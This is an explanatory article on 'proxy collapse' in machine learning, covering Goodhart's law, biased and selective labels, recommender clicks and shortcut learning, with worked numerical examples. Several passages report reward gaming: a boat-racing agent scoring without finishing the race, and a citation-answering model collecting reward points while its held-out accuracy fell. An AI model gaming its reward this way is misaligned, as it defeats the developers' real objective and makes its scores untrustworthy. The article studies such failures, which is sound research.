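# Proxy collapse in machine learning: when a model optimises a stand-in signal instead of the real objective

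## What is proxy collapse?

Proxy collapse is a failure in which a machine-learning model optimises a measurable stand-in signal instead of the outcome people want, and success on that outcome stalls or falls. Economists and social scientists have described similar failures under various names since at least 1940, mostly in schools, governments and firms. The term has no agreed meaning, so it needs a working definition, and understanding that definition requires some idea of how a model learns.

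### How a model learns from a score

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nobody writes the rules that turn its inputs into outputs. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) notes that, unlike in ordinary software, an optimising algorithm sets the parameters, which are so hard to interpret that a programmer cannot simply look up what the system responds to.

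In supervised learning, the algorithm learns from examples that each pair inputs, called features, with a recorded answer, called the label. The model predicts the label, a formula measures the prediction's error, and the algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L(θ) is the average error, ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase in error, and η is a small step size. Training repeats this step many times. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions and receives a numerical reward instead of recorded answers, and the algorithm makes high-reward actions more likely.

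Suppose the engineers at a video site want to suggest videos that viewers will be glad they watched. That gladness is the target, the outcome people want predicted or achieved. The engineers can't observe it directly, but they can count minutes watched. Minutes watched is a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the target because the two are correlated. The engineers train the system to predict or increase minutes watched, without any measure of gladness. If it trains on past viewing records, the minutes in each record are the label, and the features might include the video's length, its title and the viewer's history. If it learns live from what viewers do next, the minutes are the reward.

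Optimising for watch time usually does little harm, since people tend to leave videos that bore them. But a video that makes people angry can keep them watching even if they don't enjoy it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention platforms that maximised clicks as a proxy for enjoyment and addicted many users and lowered their wellbeing, though they offer this as an illustration and give no measurements.

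In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) give three reasons why anyone pursuing a complicated goal ends up using a proxy instead of the goal itself. The goal is often impossible to observe directly. Nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, so any measure leaves something out. And choosing consistently between options requires a ranking, which encourages people to use a single number. The last reason applies directly to machine learning, because the standard algorithm needs one number to increase or decrease.

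### A working definition

As a working definition, proxy collapse occurs when a model tracks the proxy rather than the target in cases where the two differ, and its success on the target then stalls or falls.

A correlation between proxy and target does not guarantee that optimising the proxy will serve the target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this formally, using M for the proxy and V for the value people place on the outcome. A positive correlation between M and V in some reference data does not establish that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected V. This is because the correlation describes outcomes people have already observed, while the policy will produce new ones and favour those that score well on M. The paper also notes that some proxies stay harmless under optimisation, and that optimising harder does not always hurt.

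A proxy can be imperfect, then, without having collapsed. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper by Neth, illustrates the difference with a toy example. A world contains two good things, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and its true value is x + y. Limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. The proxy counts only x, because beauty is hard to measure.

Both x and y start at 2 units, for a true value of 4. The budget has slack, so x can rise to 4 without reducing beauty (y), which brings the true value to 6. The target improves by half even though the proxy ignores half of what matters. After that, x can rise further only if y falls. At the limit, x reaches about 4.25 and y falls to zero, for a true value of about 4.25. The word "collapse" should refer to this final stretch, where the proxy gains about 0.25 points and the target loses about 1.75.

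The word "falls" needs a baseline. In this example, the end state is slightly better than the starting point but worse than the peak of 6 and the best feasible total of about 6.64. Neth therefore separates the loss relative to the best available outcome from the loss relative to the status quo. The second can be negative, meaning a gain, even when the first is large.

A real case therefore counts as proxy collapse only if it passes three checks:

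1. Somebody measured the target independently of the proxy. If the proxy is the only measurement, its rise is the only fact available.
2. Somebody showed that the model tracks the proxy where the two differ. Models also fail for duller reasons, such as too little data or a software bug.
3. Success on the target stalled or fell against a stated comparison, such as an earlier point in training, a model trained on a better signal, or the practice that the model replaced.

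*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a training run in which a model was trained to search for information and answer questions with citations. The model earned separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded, for correct formatting, and for getting the answer right. It could earn most of these points without being right, and the points for correctness were the hardest to earn. The training score rose while accuracy fell on questions kept out of training.

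The engineers first suspected that the length limit was cutting answers short. They doubled it, but the collapse came back, so they blamed the structure of the reward. The run clearly passes the first and third checks, because held-out accuracy is a separate measure and it dropped during training. The evidence for the second check is the behaviour they saw and the failed length fix, which ruled out one rival explanation. A more direct test would be to change only the reward and see whether accuracy recovers.

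### Names for neighbouring ideas

Few authors use the phrase "proxy collapse", and those who do may not use it as defined above. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, applies it mainly to institutions, such as software organisations that pursue ticket closures at the expense of reliability, or hospitals that pursue patient satisfaction at the expense of accurate diagnosis. Parris gives no formal definition and suggests only that similar dynamics may arise in AI systems trained on human preferences. The paper's own concept, "semantic reward collapse", refers to combining different complaints about an answer (that it was false, slow or badly formatted) into one number, so that the training signal no longer distinguishes between them. This might contribute to a proxy collapse, but the concept covers any such loss of information, whether or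 not the real objective suffers. Parris presents it as a hypothesis for others to test.

The best-known related idea is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. He claimed that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", where "target" means the thing people aim at, which is the proxy in the vocabulary above. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably made it first. John and colleagues list other related ideas, including "goal displacement" in bureaucracies, for which they cite a 1940 paper by the sociologist Robert Merton,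 and the "McNamara fallacy", a name that comes from the use of body counts to measure progress in the Vietnam War.

Goodhart's law is both narrower and broader than proxy collapse. It is narrower because it concerns a statistical relationship that held until someone tried to exploit it, so it does not naturally cover a label that measured the wrong thing from the start. It is also broader, since such a relationship can break without harming the outcome people care about. Manheim and Garrabrant describe interventions that raise the metric and break its link to the goal, but leave progress towards the goal unchanged.

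John and colleagues prefer the term "proxy failure", by analogy with market failure, for a divergence between proxy and goal, which may be partial. Neth borrows the term but restricts it to cases where true value falls as the proxy rises. Neth's usage is close to the second half of the working definition, while the original usage is weaker, so readers have to check which meaning an author intends.

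Hendrycks and colleagues use "proxy gaming" to describe an optimiser or an adversary exploiting holes in a proxy. In their machine example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The term fits that agent well, but it is less apt for a medical risk model that has merely reproduced a bad label, because that model hasn't found a loophole.

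*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, uses the term "proxy-target divergence". It considers tests run after training as well as training itself. A benchmark score can improve while the ability it is supposed to represent remains uncertain. Such a case is worth investigating, but it does not pass the first check without an independent measurement of the ability.

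Model collapse and mode collapse are different problems from proxy collapse, despite the similar names. Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on the output of other models or of their own earlier versions. In mode collapse, a generative model keeps producing a few kinds of output and neglects the rest. Either can happen without a proxy causing it, though a model that has found one high-scoring style may show both mode collapse and proxy collapse. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that researchers have defined model collapse in so many ways that the same results can count as a collapse under one definition but not another.

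### One failure or several?

A model can arrive at proxy collapse by three routes:

- **A wrong label:** the recorded answer differs from the target in a systematic way, and the model learns to reproduce the difference.
- **A shortcut feature:** the model relies on an input that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the target.
- **Optimisation pressure:** training or selection pushes so hard towards high values of the proxy that the model reaches behaviour for which proxy and target no longer agree.

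Researchers disagree about whether these deserve a single name. John and colleagues make the strongest claim that they do, proposing one mechanism for institutions, animals, brains and machines. They open with a bounty on rats in Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid for each dead rat and later for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Then tailless rats appeared in the streets, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people began farming rats for the reward. When the programme ended, the farmers released their now worthless animals, and the rat population surged.

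A regulator (the colonial government) has a goal (fewer rats) and rewards or selects agents (the residents) according to a proxy (tails). Pressure towards failure arises when feedback depends on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do nothing for the goal. Hunting rats served both the goal and the proxy, but residents could also get tails by breeding rats or by cutting off tails without killing the rats. Actions that serve only the proxy often take less effort, so feedback that rewards the proxy will sooner or later favour them.

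This can happen without anyone intending it. In John and colleagues' account of sexual selection, the agents are peacocks and the proxy is plumage. In their machine-learning examples, the agents are the possible strategies or outcomes that an algorithm selects from. Failure is not certain, since other constraints may keep the proxy aligned with the goal. They say that their claim that complexity makes divergence more likely still needs a rigorous test, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like.

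The journal published the article with mixed responses from other researchers. Browning and Veit accept the idea and apply it to animal welfare science, where they argue that a long reliance on stress measures such as hormone levels led researchers to neglect other parts of welfare. Bartlett objects that the article treats natural selection and the deliberate selection of actions as equivalent, although only deliberate selection can involve taking a step for the sake of a later result.

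The most important objection for machine learning comes from Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues, who argue in *Proxy failures in practice* that many proxies fail without a feedback loop to widen the gap between proxy and objective. Profit, for instance, is a poor measure of a scientific publisher's performance, because researchers supply manuscripts and peer review for free and copyright gives the publisher monopoly power. Profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent reflect those conditions, so the measure misleads even if nobody games it. Similarly, a wrong label creates a gap before training begins, and training reproduces it without having to enlarge it. Shortcut features also fit the unified account awkwardly, because the label can be perfectly accurate while the misleading proxy is among the inputs.

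Burns considers mental rules of thumb, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These proxies sometimes mislead, but they do not become less reliable with use. Burns suspects that proxies degrade when the regulator and agents want different things. If so, better aligning their goals would help more than improving the proxy. This explanation is plausible for the residents of Hanoi, who needed the income. It is harder to apply to the search-and-citation model, whose accuracy fell even though the engineers supplied the only objective in training.

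Fernández-Dols argues that the problem lies in the goal. Abstractions such as justice and safety have no single correct measure, so calling a proxy a success or a failure assumes a standard that may not exist. This affects the first of the three checks, because nobody can independently measure a target that people cannot agree on. In those cases, a charge of proxy collapse remains a suspicion.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish at least four mechanisms that can break the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

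In the *regressional* case, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, M = G + ε. Selecting for high M selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise, so the selected candidates achieve less of the goal, on average, than their proxy scores suggest. If G and ε are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, a candidate that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. In this simple model, however, the expected goal value still rises with the proxy, at half the rate, so the shortfall does not count as collapse under the working definition.

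In the *extremal* case, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the objective does not hold. The proxy may have been a simplification that worked only over the observed range, like a straight line fitted to the flat part of a curve. Or conditions may change beyond some threshold. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings stop matching the damage.

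In causal proxy collapse, acting on the proxy changes its link to the real objective. Wind-speed records may justify building windmills on a site, but enough windmills will alter the wind. Similarly, a teacher who raises the grades in the register does not change how much students have learned.

Proxy collapse is *adversarial* when another party with different aims exploits the proxy. In the standard example, which may be legend, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

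In an appendix, John and colleagues group the regressional and extremal mechanisms as errors of inference and the causal and adversarial mechanisms as errors of control, treating the adversarial mechanism as a special case of the causal one. The grouping is reasonable, but the practical differences remain. For example, more precise measurement reduces regressional noise but does not stop a teacher from rewriting the register. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the mechanisms often occur together, but separate them because the differences matter in practice.

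The unified account describes what many failures have in common better than it explains any particular one. For language models, Ulurmak and Kurban call the four categories "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", because the cause can't be inferred from a symptom such as a rising score and a falling outcome alone. Similarly, any of the three routes (a wrong label, a shortcut feature or excessive optimisation) can leave a model with a good score and a bad result, so telling them apart takes evidence about the label, the inputs and the course of training.

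## What happens when the training label measures the wrong thing?

Suppose a health service wants a model that finds people with diabetes. Its records show only who has been diagnosed, so the engineers use diagnosis as the label, which misses people with undiagnosed diabetes. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses this example and cites an estimate that, among Americans with diabetes, 29% of those without health insurance and 16% of those with it have never been diagnosed.

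If exactly 10% of people in both an insured group and an uninsured group have diabetes, and nobody receives a false diagnosis, the label marks 8.4% of the insured group and 7.1% of the uninsured group as diabetic. A model that predicts the label perfectly will predict those same rates. It will therefore understate the risk in both groups and rank the uninsured group as lower risk, although diabetes is equally common in both. Training on more data would bring the model's predictions closer to 8.4% and 7.1%, not to the true rate of 10%.

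A label has "label bias" when it differs systematically from the target. If training minimises squared error, the best possible model outputs the average label among people with the same features, and the target never enters the calculation. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a paper on ranking short videos by viewers' satisfaction, writes the error of a model f on the target as R(f) = R_proxy(f) + Δ, where R_proxy(f) is its error on the proxy labels and Δ is the gap between the two errors. Training reduces only R_proxy(f). Because Δ also depends on the model, it can grow while the training error falls.

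### Random and systematic error

Random mistakes in the label do much less harm, at least in classification. If a careless clerk flips each yes-or-no label with the same probability p, whoever the person is, a model with a true error rate of R will disagree with the clerk's labels at a rate of p + (1 − 2p)R. That rate rises with R as long as p is below one half, so the model that does best on the clerk's labels is also, on average, the best on the true labels. The survey *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives this preserved ordering of models as the reason ordinary training still works under random noise.

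Training can tolerate more wrong labels when there are more categories. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that with ten categories, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong. If 80% are wrong, the correct category still receives 20% of the labels, while each of the other nine receives about 9%. In the paper's experiment, the accuracy of a small neural network trained on handwritten digits stayed near the clean-label level until the error rate approached 90%, then dropped sharply.

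Training on flipped labels requires more data. Flipping 40% of yes-or-no labels shrinks the correct answer's lead to a fifth of its original size. Zhu and colleagues derive an error bound containing the term (1/κ)√(1/n), where κ is the fraction of the signal that survives and n is the number of examples. When κ is one fifth, the same guarantee requires 25 times as many examples.

Systematic label errors reduce accuracy by an amount that does not shrink with more training examples. Let ε be the share of inputs for which the label errors change the most likely category, and let K be the number of categories. In the worst case, any method that uses only the bad labels loses (1 − 1/K)ε in accuracy. For example, if annotators label every husky as a wolf, another million photographs labelled the same way will not correct the error.

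Mikhaeil and colleagues derive a similar result for linear regression. Suppose the label's error (label minus target) rises by b for each standard deviation increase in some feature. The trained model's weight on that feature is then off by b, which adds at least b² to its squared error on the target, whatever the sample size. If the label's error is unrelated to the features, b is zero.

Some human labelling errors do little damage. In one set of everyday photographs labelled by people, 40% of the labels were wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the errors changed the most likely category for at most about 4% of the images. A simple classifier trained on these labels reached 95.7% accuracy, using image features that another network had learned without labels. A large network trained from scratch on noisy labels did worse because it had enough capacity to memorise the mistakes.

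Even random label errors can distort predicted probabilities. If a clerk flips 10% of labels at random, someone with a true risk of 5% appears to have a 14% risk, and a clinic that treats everyone above 10% would treat that person by mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites a related earlier finding that training on error-prone labels can cause systematic bias even when the individual errors are unsystematic.

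Label errors that fall mainly on one group are systematic across the population, even if they look random within the group. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that such errors consistently make the model perform worse for that group. Even when label bias is fairly weak, leaving a disadvantaged group out of the training data could serve its members better than including them with biased labels.

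### Why more information can make predictions worse

Engineers often give a model every feature they have, expecting it to learn to ignore the useless ones. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can make the model worse when the label is biased.

The main example is the risk score that an American judge may consult when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. The score is meant to predict future crime, but its training label is future arrest, which depends both on what people do and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. One study found that the concentration of police in certain areas of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticketing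 varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, they will probably also commit fewer offences in future, but still be more likely to be arrested. A model trained to predict arrests therefore raises their score because of where they live, when a model that predicts crime should lower it.

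Statisticians would call past arrests a collider, a variable with two causes, which here are behaviour and policing. These causes may be unrelated in the whole population. But among people with the same number of arrests, those who are policed more heavily tend to have committed less crime, because policing accounts for more of their record. A model that already uses past arrests compares people with the same record, so this negative relationship applies whenever someone adds neighbourhood as an input.

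Neighbourhood can also stand in for race, which is a separate concern. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys definitions of proxies for sensitive traits, and sets the label problem aside by assuming that everyone accepts reconviction as a substitute for reoffending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theorem addresses the label problem, but only in terms of accuracy.

Let Y be the target, Y′ the label, X the features already in the model and Z the extra feature. The simple model predicts the average of Y′ given X, and the complex model predicts the average of Y′ given X and Z. Call the complex model's prediction Ŷ. Theorem 1 gives the difference between their mean squared errors (MSE) on the target:

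MSE(complex) − MSE(simple) = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

E stands for an average, Var for variance and Cov for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The difference between the first two terms measures how much Z helps to predict the label. It is never negative, and it counts against the complex model because Z makes the predictions vary more, which adds error unless the variation follows the target. Only the last term can offset this. The complex model does worse if, among people with the same X, its predictions move against the target or have no relation to it.

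Corollary 1 turns this into a rule for a single feature, Z, provided that Z enters the label prediction with a constant weight. Z should be left out if, given the other features, it correlates with the label and the target in opposite directions. It should also be left out if it affects the prediction but has no correlation with the target.

Opposite signs are sufficient for harm but not necessary. For a constant weight c, the right-hand side of the theorem simplifies to c × [Cov(Y′, Z | X) − 2Cov(Y, Z | X)], averaged over X. A feature with a positive weight therefore does harm whenever its covariance with the target is less than half its covariance with the label. It can point the right way and still push the prediction too far. (This assumes that label and target share a scale, as squared error requires.)

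In their simulated version of the arrest example, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues put every variable on the same scale and set the effects of policing and behaviour on arrests at 0.4 each. If β, the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, is zero, then among people with the same past arrests, neighbourhood has a covariance of about 0.31 with future arrests and −0.06 with future crime. The signs stay opposite until β reaches about 0.09. But under the full formula, leaving neighbourhood out is still better until β is about 0.38, nearly as strong as the effect of policing on arrests.

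If the label is the target plus independent noise, adding a feature never increases the average error. The usual advice to include every available feature therefore works when label error is random, but fails when it is systematic.

### A worked example with spending and need

Suppose a clinic wants to rank patients by their need for care, N, but can only record spending. Patients also differ in their access to care, Z, which raises spending regardless of need. Past spending is S = N + Z + e and future spending is F = N + Z + e′, where e and e′ are random variation. N, Z, e and e′ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The clinic trains a linear model with F as the label.

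Past spending alone (S) has a correlation of 2/3, or 0.67, with F, because each has a variance of 3 and their shared terms, N and Z, give them a covariance of 2. Its correlation with need is 1/√3, or 0.58, because S shares only N with need.

A model that has both past spending (S) and access (Z) can subtract Z from S, which leaves need plus luck (N + e). Need and luck have equal variance, so the best estimate of N is half of that remainder, (S − Z)/2. Future spending (F) also includes Z, so the best prediction of F is (S − Z)/2 + Z = (S + Z)/2, or (N + 2Z + e)/2.

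Halving a prediction does not change its correlations, so we can use N + 2Z + e, which has a variance of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Its covariance with F is 1 + 2 = 3, so their correlation is 3/√18, or 0.71. Its covariance with N is 1, so their correlation is 1/√6, or 0.41.

| Features | Label used in training | Correlation with future spending | Correlation with need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past spending | Future spending | 0.67 | 0.58 |
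| Past spending and access | Future spending | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Past spending and access | Need | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Adding access to the model improves its predictions of future spending, which the clinic can check, but worsens its predictions of need, which the clinic cares about. Among patients with the same past spending, access has a covariance of 1/3 with future spending and −1/3 with need. The first two terms of the theorem's formula together contribute 1/6 and the last contributes 1/3. Their sum, 1/2, is exactly the rise in squared error on need, from 1 to 1.5. Compared with the model that uses past spending alone, this meets the working definition of proxy collapse, though in an invented population.

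The last row of the table shows that access is a useful feature when the label is right. A model trained on need would predict (S − Z)/2, which gives access a weight of minus one half, whereas the spending model gives it plus one half. Leaving access out prevents the model from giving it the wrong sign, but also discards the information it carries about need.

### Testing the rule on real records

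Applying the rule requires knowing how the feature relates to the target, which usually nobody has measured. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore simulated the target. They used real data on age, past arrests, location and later rearrest for 25,918 cases of people arrested for a felony in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area.

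No record shows who went on to commit a crime, so the study generated that outcome from a formula. Each person's chance of offending depended on age, past arrests and a number ρ (rho), the assumed link between a heavily policed area and offending. The study repeated the comparison with different values of ρ. The model without location identified future offenders better when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

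Because ρ already describes people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, choosing a negative value is close to assuming the corollary's condition. The study still shows that the pattern holds with real features and a different measure of accuracy, the chance of ranking a random offender above a random non-offender. But it can't show that using location makes real crime prediction worse, because nobody has measured ρ. The study fails the first check for proxy collapse because it has no independent measurement of the target.

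The diabetes example is a stronger test because its target is real. Mikhaeil and colleagues used a US health survey that records both diagnoses and blood sugar, so they could identify people with undiagnosed diabetes. Models trained on diagnosis underestimated the risk, and adding insurance status as a feature made the predictions worse, as the theorem would suggest. The researchers present this as an illustration of their method, not a full case study. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also ran a health-care test, using spending as the label for need.

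### Outcomes that exist only for some people

An accurate label can still mislead if only some people have one. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. A hospital gets a final diagnosis only for patients it tests, and police usually find out what a driver is carrying only if they search the car. Researchers call these selective labels. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that they make evaluation difficult because the data come from the decision process that people hope to improve.

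In a hypothetical example, a loan officer reviews 100 applicants with low incomes. Twenty have a wealthy guarantor, which the officer knows but the database does not record. The officer approves those 20, and 19 of them repay. Of the other 80, 40 would have repaid. A model trained on the approved loans learns that 95% of low-income applicants repay, when the true figure is 59%. Every label in the training data is correct, and testing the model on other approved loans would not reveal the mistake, because the same officer chose them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies of lending algorithms in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

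Retraining may not correct the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model scores each applicant by multiplying one feature, x, by a weight, and accepts anyone who scores zero or higher. With any positive weight, it accepts only people with x = 1, all of whom turn out well. Retraining on them therefore raises the weight to the maximum allowed, regardless of how the rejected applicants would have turned out.

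Without further assumptions, the data often support only a range of answers. In the loan example, 19 applicants repay and the 80 rejected ones could all have repaid or all defaulted, so the true repayment rate is between 19% and 99%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives bounds for when the human decision-maker has information the algorithm lacks. To get a single figure, it assumes that approval is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. The guarantor breaks the first assumption, and a strict income cut-off would break the second.

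Sometimes the missing outcome does not exist. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that are hidden, such as whether an untested patient has a disease, from outcomes that exist only after acceptance, such as whether an applicant repays a loan. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) considers a similar problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It evaluates the model as usual on patients whose outcome is certain, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the others. This covers more patients, but the guesses are another proxy.

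### Clicks and hidden preferences

When the label comes from people's behaviour, designers have to decide what the behaviour means. In *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022) simulated a film service that counts a click as satisfaction. The service has 100 categories and shows 20 films at a time, mostly from the categories with the highest click rates, with some chosen at random. It works well for simulated users who click only on films they like. In one run, the best possible list would satisfy the user 15 times on average, and the service averaged 14.95 over 1,000 rounds.

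One simulated user likes only category 90, does not know its name, and clicks each film down the list until finding a suitable one, so the unsuitable films above it also get clicks. Low-numbered categories end up with perfect click rates, and because the service settles ties by category number, they push category 90 off the list. The service's estimate of satisfaction reaches its maximum of 20 per list, while actual satisfaction falls towards zero. A random list would have included category 90 a fifth of the time.

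This result depends heavily on how the service breaks ties. If it settled them at random, category 90 would eventually return and stay, though that could take a very long time. The results are also milder for a less extreme user, who likes four categories to different degrees. This user's satisfaction ends up at 0.88 per list, compared with a best possible figure of about 0.998, while the service's own estimate is far too high at 5.92. The service still beats chance in this case, although Zobel and colleagues argue that random lists would do better for this user too. By their own formula, a random list would score only about 0.59, because it would include each of the four categories a fifth of the time.

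In a further simulation, clicks do reflect satisfaction, but the service's categories miss what the user cares about. The user wants films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, but the service sorts films by genre. After each click, it shows more films from that genre, which now has fewer suitable films left, so it does slightly worse than random selection. Half the films in every genre are suitable at the start, so genre initially doesn't help the service predict which films the user wants. The simulation shows that missing features can have this effect, but it is a poor guide to how often they do.

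Zobel and colleagues conclude that such a system cannot detect its own failure. This is true if clicks are its only evidence, but asking users what they thought of the films would reveal the problem.

### Learning about a target that nobody recorded

The two groups' diagnosis rates of 8.4% and 7.1% fit equal illness with unequal diagnosis just as well as unequal illness with equal diagnosis. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". Learning about the target from proxy labels alone therefore requires an assumption about how the two are related, and recent papers differ mainly in the assumption they make.

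One option is to limit how bad the label can be. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows the error rates to vary with the features, but requires the false-positive and false-negative rates to sum to less than 1 for every input. If they summed to exactly 1, the label would carry no information about the truth. Meeting this condition makes correction possible, but correction is still needed. The diabetes label easily meets the condition, with rates of 0 and 0.29 for uninsured people, yet ordinary training on it still gives biased risk estimates.

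Other methods compare several imperfect labels. The method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) needs at least three labels per item, perhaps from different people or language models. The paper warns that ignoring label errors can bias later analysis even when the labels are more than 90% accurate. Agreement between labels is weak evidence if they share mistakes, as labels from language models with similar training data may. Comparing labels may also reveal two hidden groups without showing which is which. According to *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025), telling them apart requires extra knowledge, such as a measure whose typical value equals the true value.

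*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) relies instead on extra measurements that the source of bias does not affect. For diabetes, these would have to be signs of the disease that are equally likely to be recorded whether or not a person has access to a doctor. Determining whether a measurement qualifies requires knowledge from outside the biased records.

A fourth approach is to write down how the bias arises. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets users do this in a short program. They might assume, for instance, that labels are always correct for one group but sometimes too unfavourable for the other. In a similar study of diabetes, Mikhaeil and colleagues assumed that uninsured people need more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis, and used published research to decide how much more severe. Their model trained on diagnoses alone, but its predictions closely matched those of a model trained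 on the disease itself.

They also applied the approach to the simulated arrest example. Their model predicted crime better than the models with and without neighbourhood, whatever the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, and nearly as well as a model trained on true behaviour. However, they had centred its key assumptions on the values used to create the data, and nobody knows the correct values for real crime. When they used wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong value for the link between neighbourhood and crime brought back systematic errors between neighbourhoods.

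*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) has a more modest aim that does not require recovering the target. Its method starts with one or more outcomes that people accept as reasonable proxies and one that the model should not predict, such as a sensitive trait or a different outcome. It then looks for evidence that the model mostly predicts the forbidden outcome. People could approve such a model if they treated a single acceptable proxy as the truth. They still have to agree on which proxies are acceptable.

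## Why does a model rely on a correlated feature instead of the intended one?

Even when every label is correct, a model can learn to predict the labels from a shortcut feature, an input with no stable link to the target. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) named this failure "shortcut learning" and advises researchers not to credit a model with a sophisticated ability when a shortcut would explain its results equally well.

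A model may rely on a shortcut because it predicts the label better than the intended feature does, which makes using it the best policy on the training data. A model may also rely on a shortcut that predicts no better, or even slightly worse, because it is easier to learn. More data of the same kind can help in the second case but not in the first.

### When the shortcut predicts better

Suppose a hospital trains a model to diagnose a disease from scans, and half of its patients have the disease. A clinical sign in the image matches the diagnosis in 85% of training cases. A tag that the scanner prints in the corner matches it in 95%, perhaps because doctors send the patients they are most worried about to one particular machine. Given the diagnosis, the sign and the tag err independently, which fixes how often each combination occurs:

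| | Tag right | Tag wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign right | 80.75% | 4.25% |
| Sign wrong | 14.25% | 0.75% |

The sign and the tag disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the tag is right in 77% of those. The most accurate classifier therefore always follows the tag, and is right 95% of the time. The sign affects only the classifier's confidence, which is 99% when the sign and tag agree and 77% when they don't.

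If a second hospital assigned patients to scanners at random, the scanner tag would match the diagnosis only half the time. A model that relies on the tag would score 50% there, while a model that used only the sign of disease would still score 85%.

Training on more patients from the original hospital would not stop the model from relying on the tag. Among 10,000 of them, the tag is right and the sign wrong about 1,425 times, and the reverse happens about 425 times. A larger sample would measure this ratio more precisely but not change it, and a test on other patients from that hospital would again give 95% accuracy.

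Training on patients from both hospitals would help. If a share q of them came from the second hospital, and the model could not tell the hospitals apart, the tag's overall accuracy would be 95% minus 45% × q. That falls below the sign's 85% once q exceeds about 22%.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, because any model that does as well as possible on the training data has to use the shortcut. One of its examples is a skin-cancer model that relied on surgeons' ink marks.

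Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, measured a similar failure. They trained a network to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Each digit was red or green, and colour matched the label in 90% of one training set and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Colour alone would give about 85% in training, so the first network had probably also memorised some examples.

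### When the shortcut is easier to learn

In many tasks, the intended features are enough to determine the label. For example, the animal itself identifies a cow in a photograph, whatever the background. Models still rely on shortcuts in these tasks, even though the shortcuts offer no gain in accuracy.

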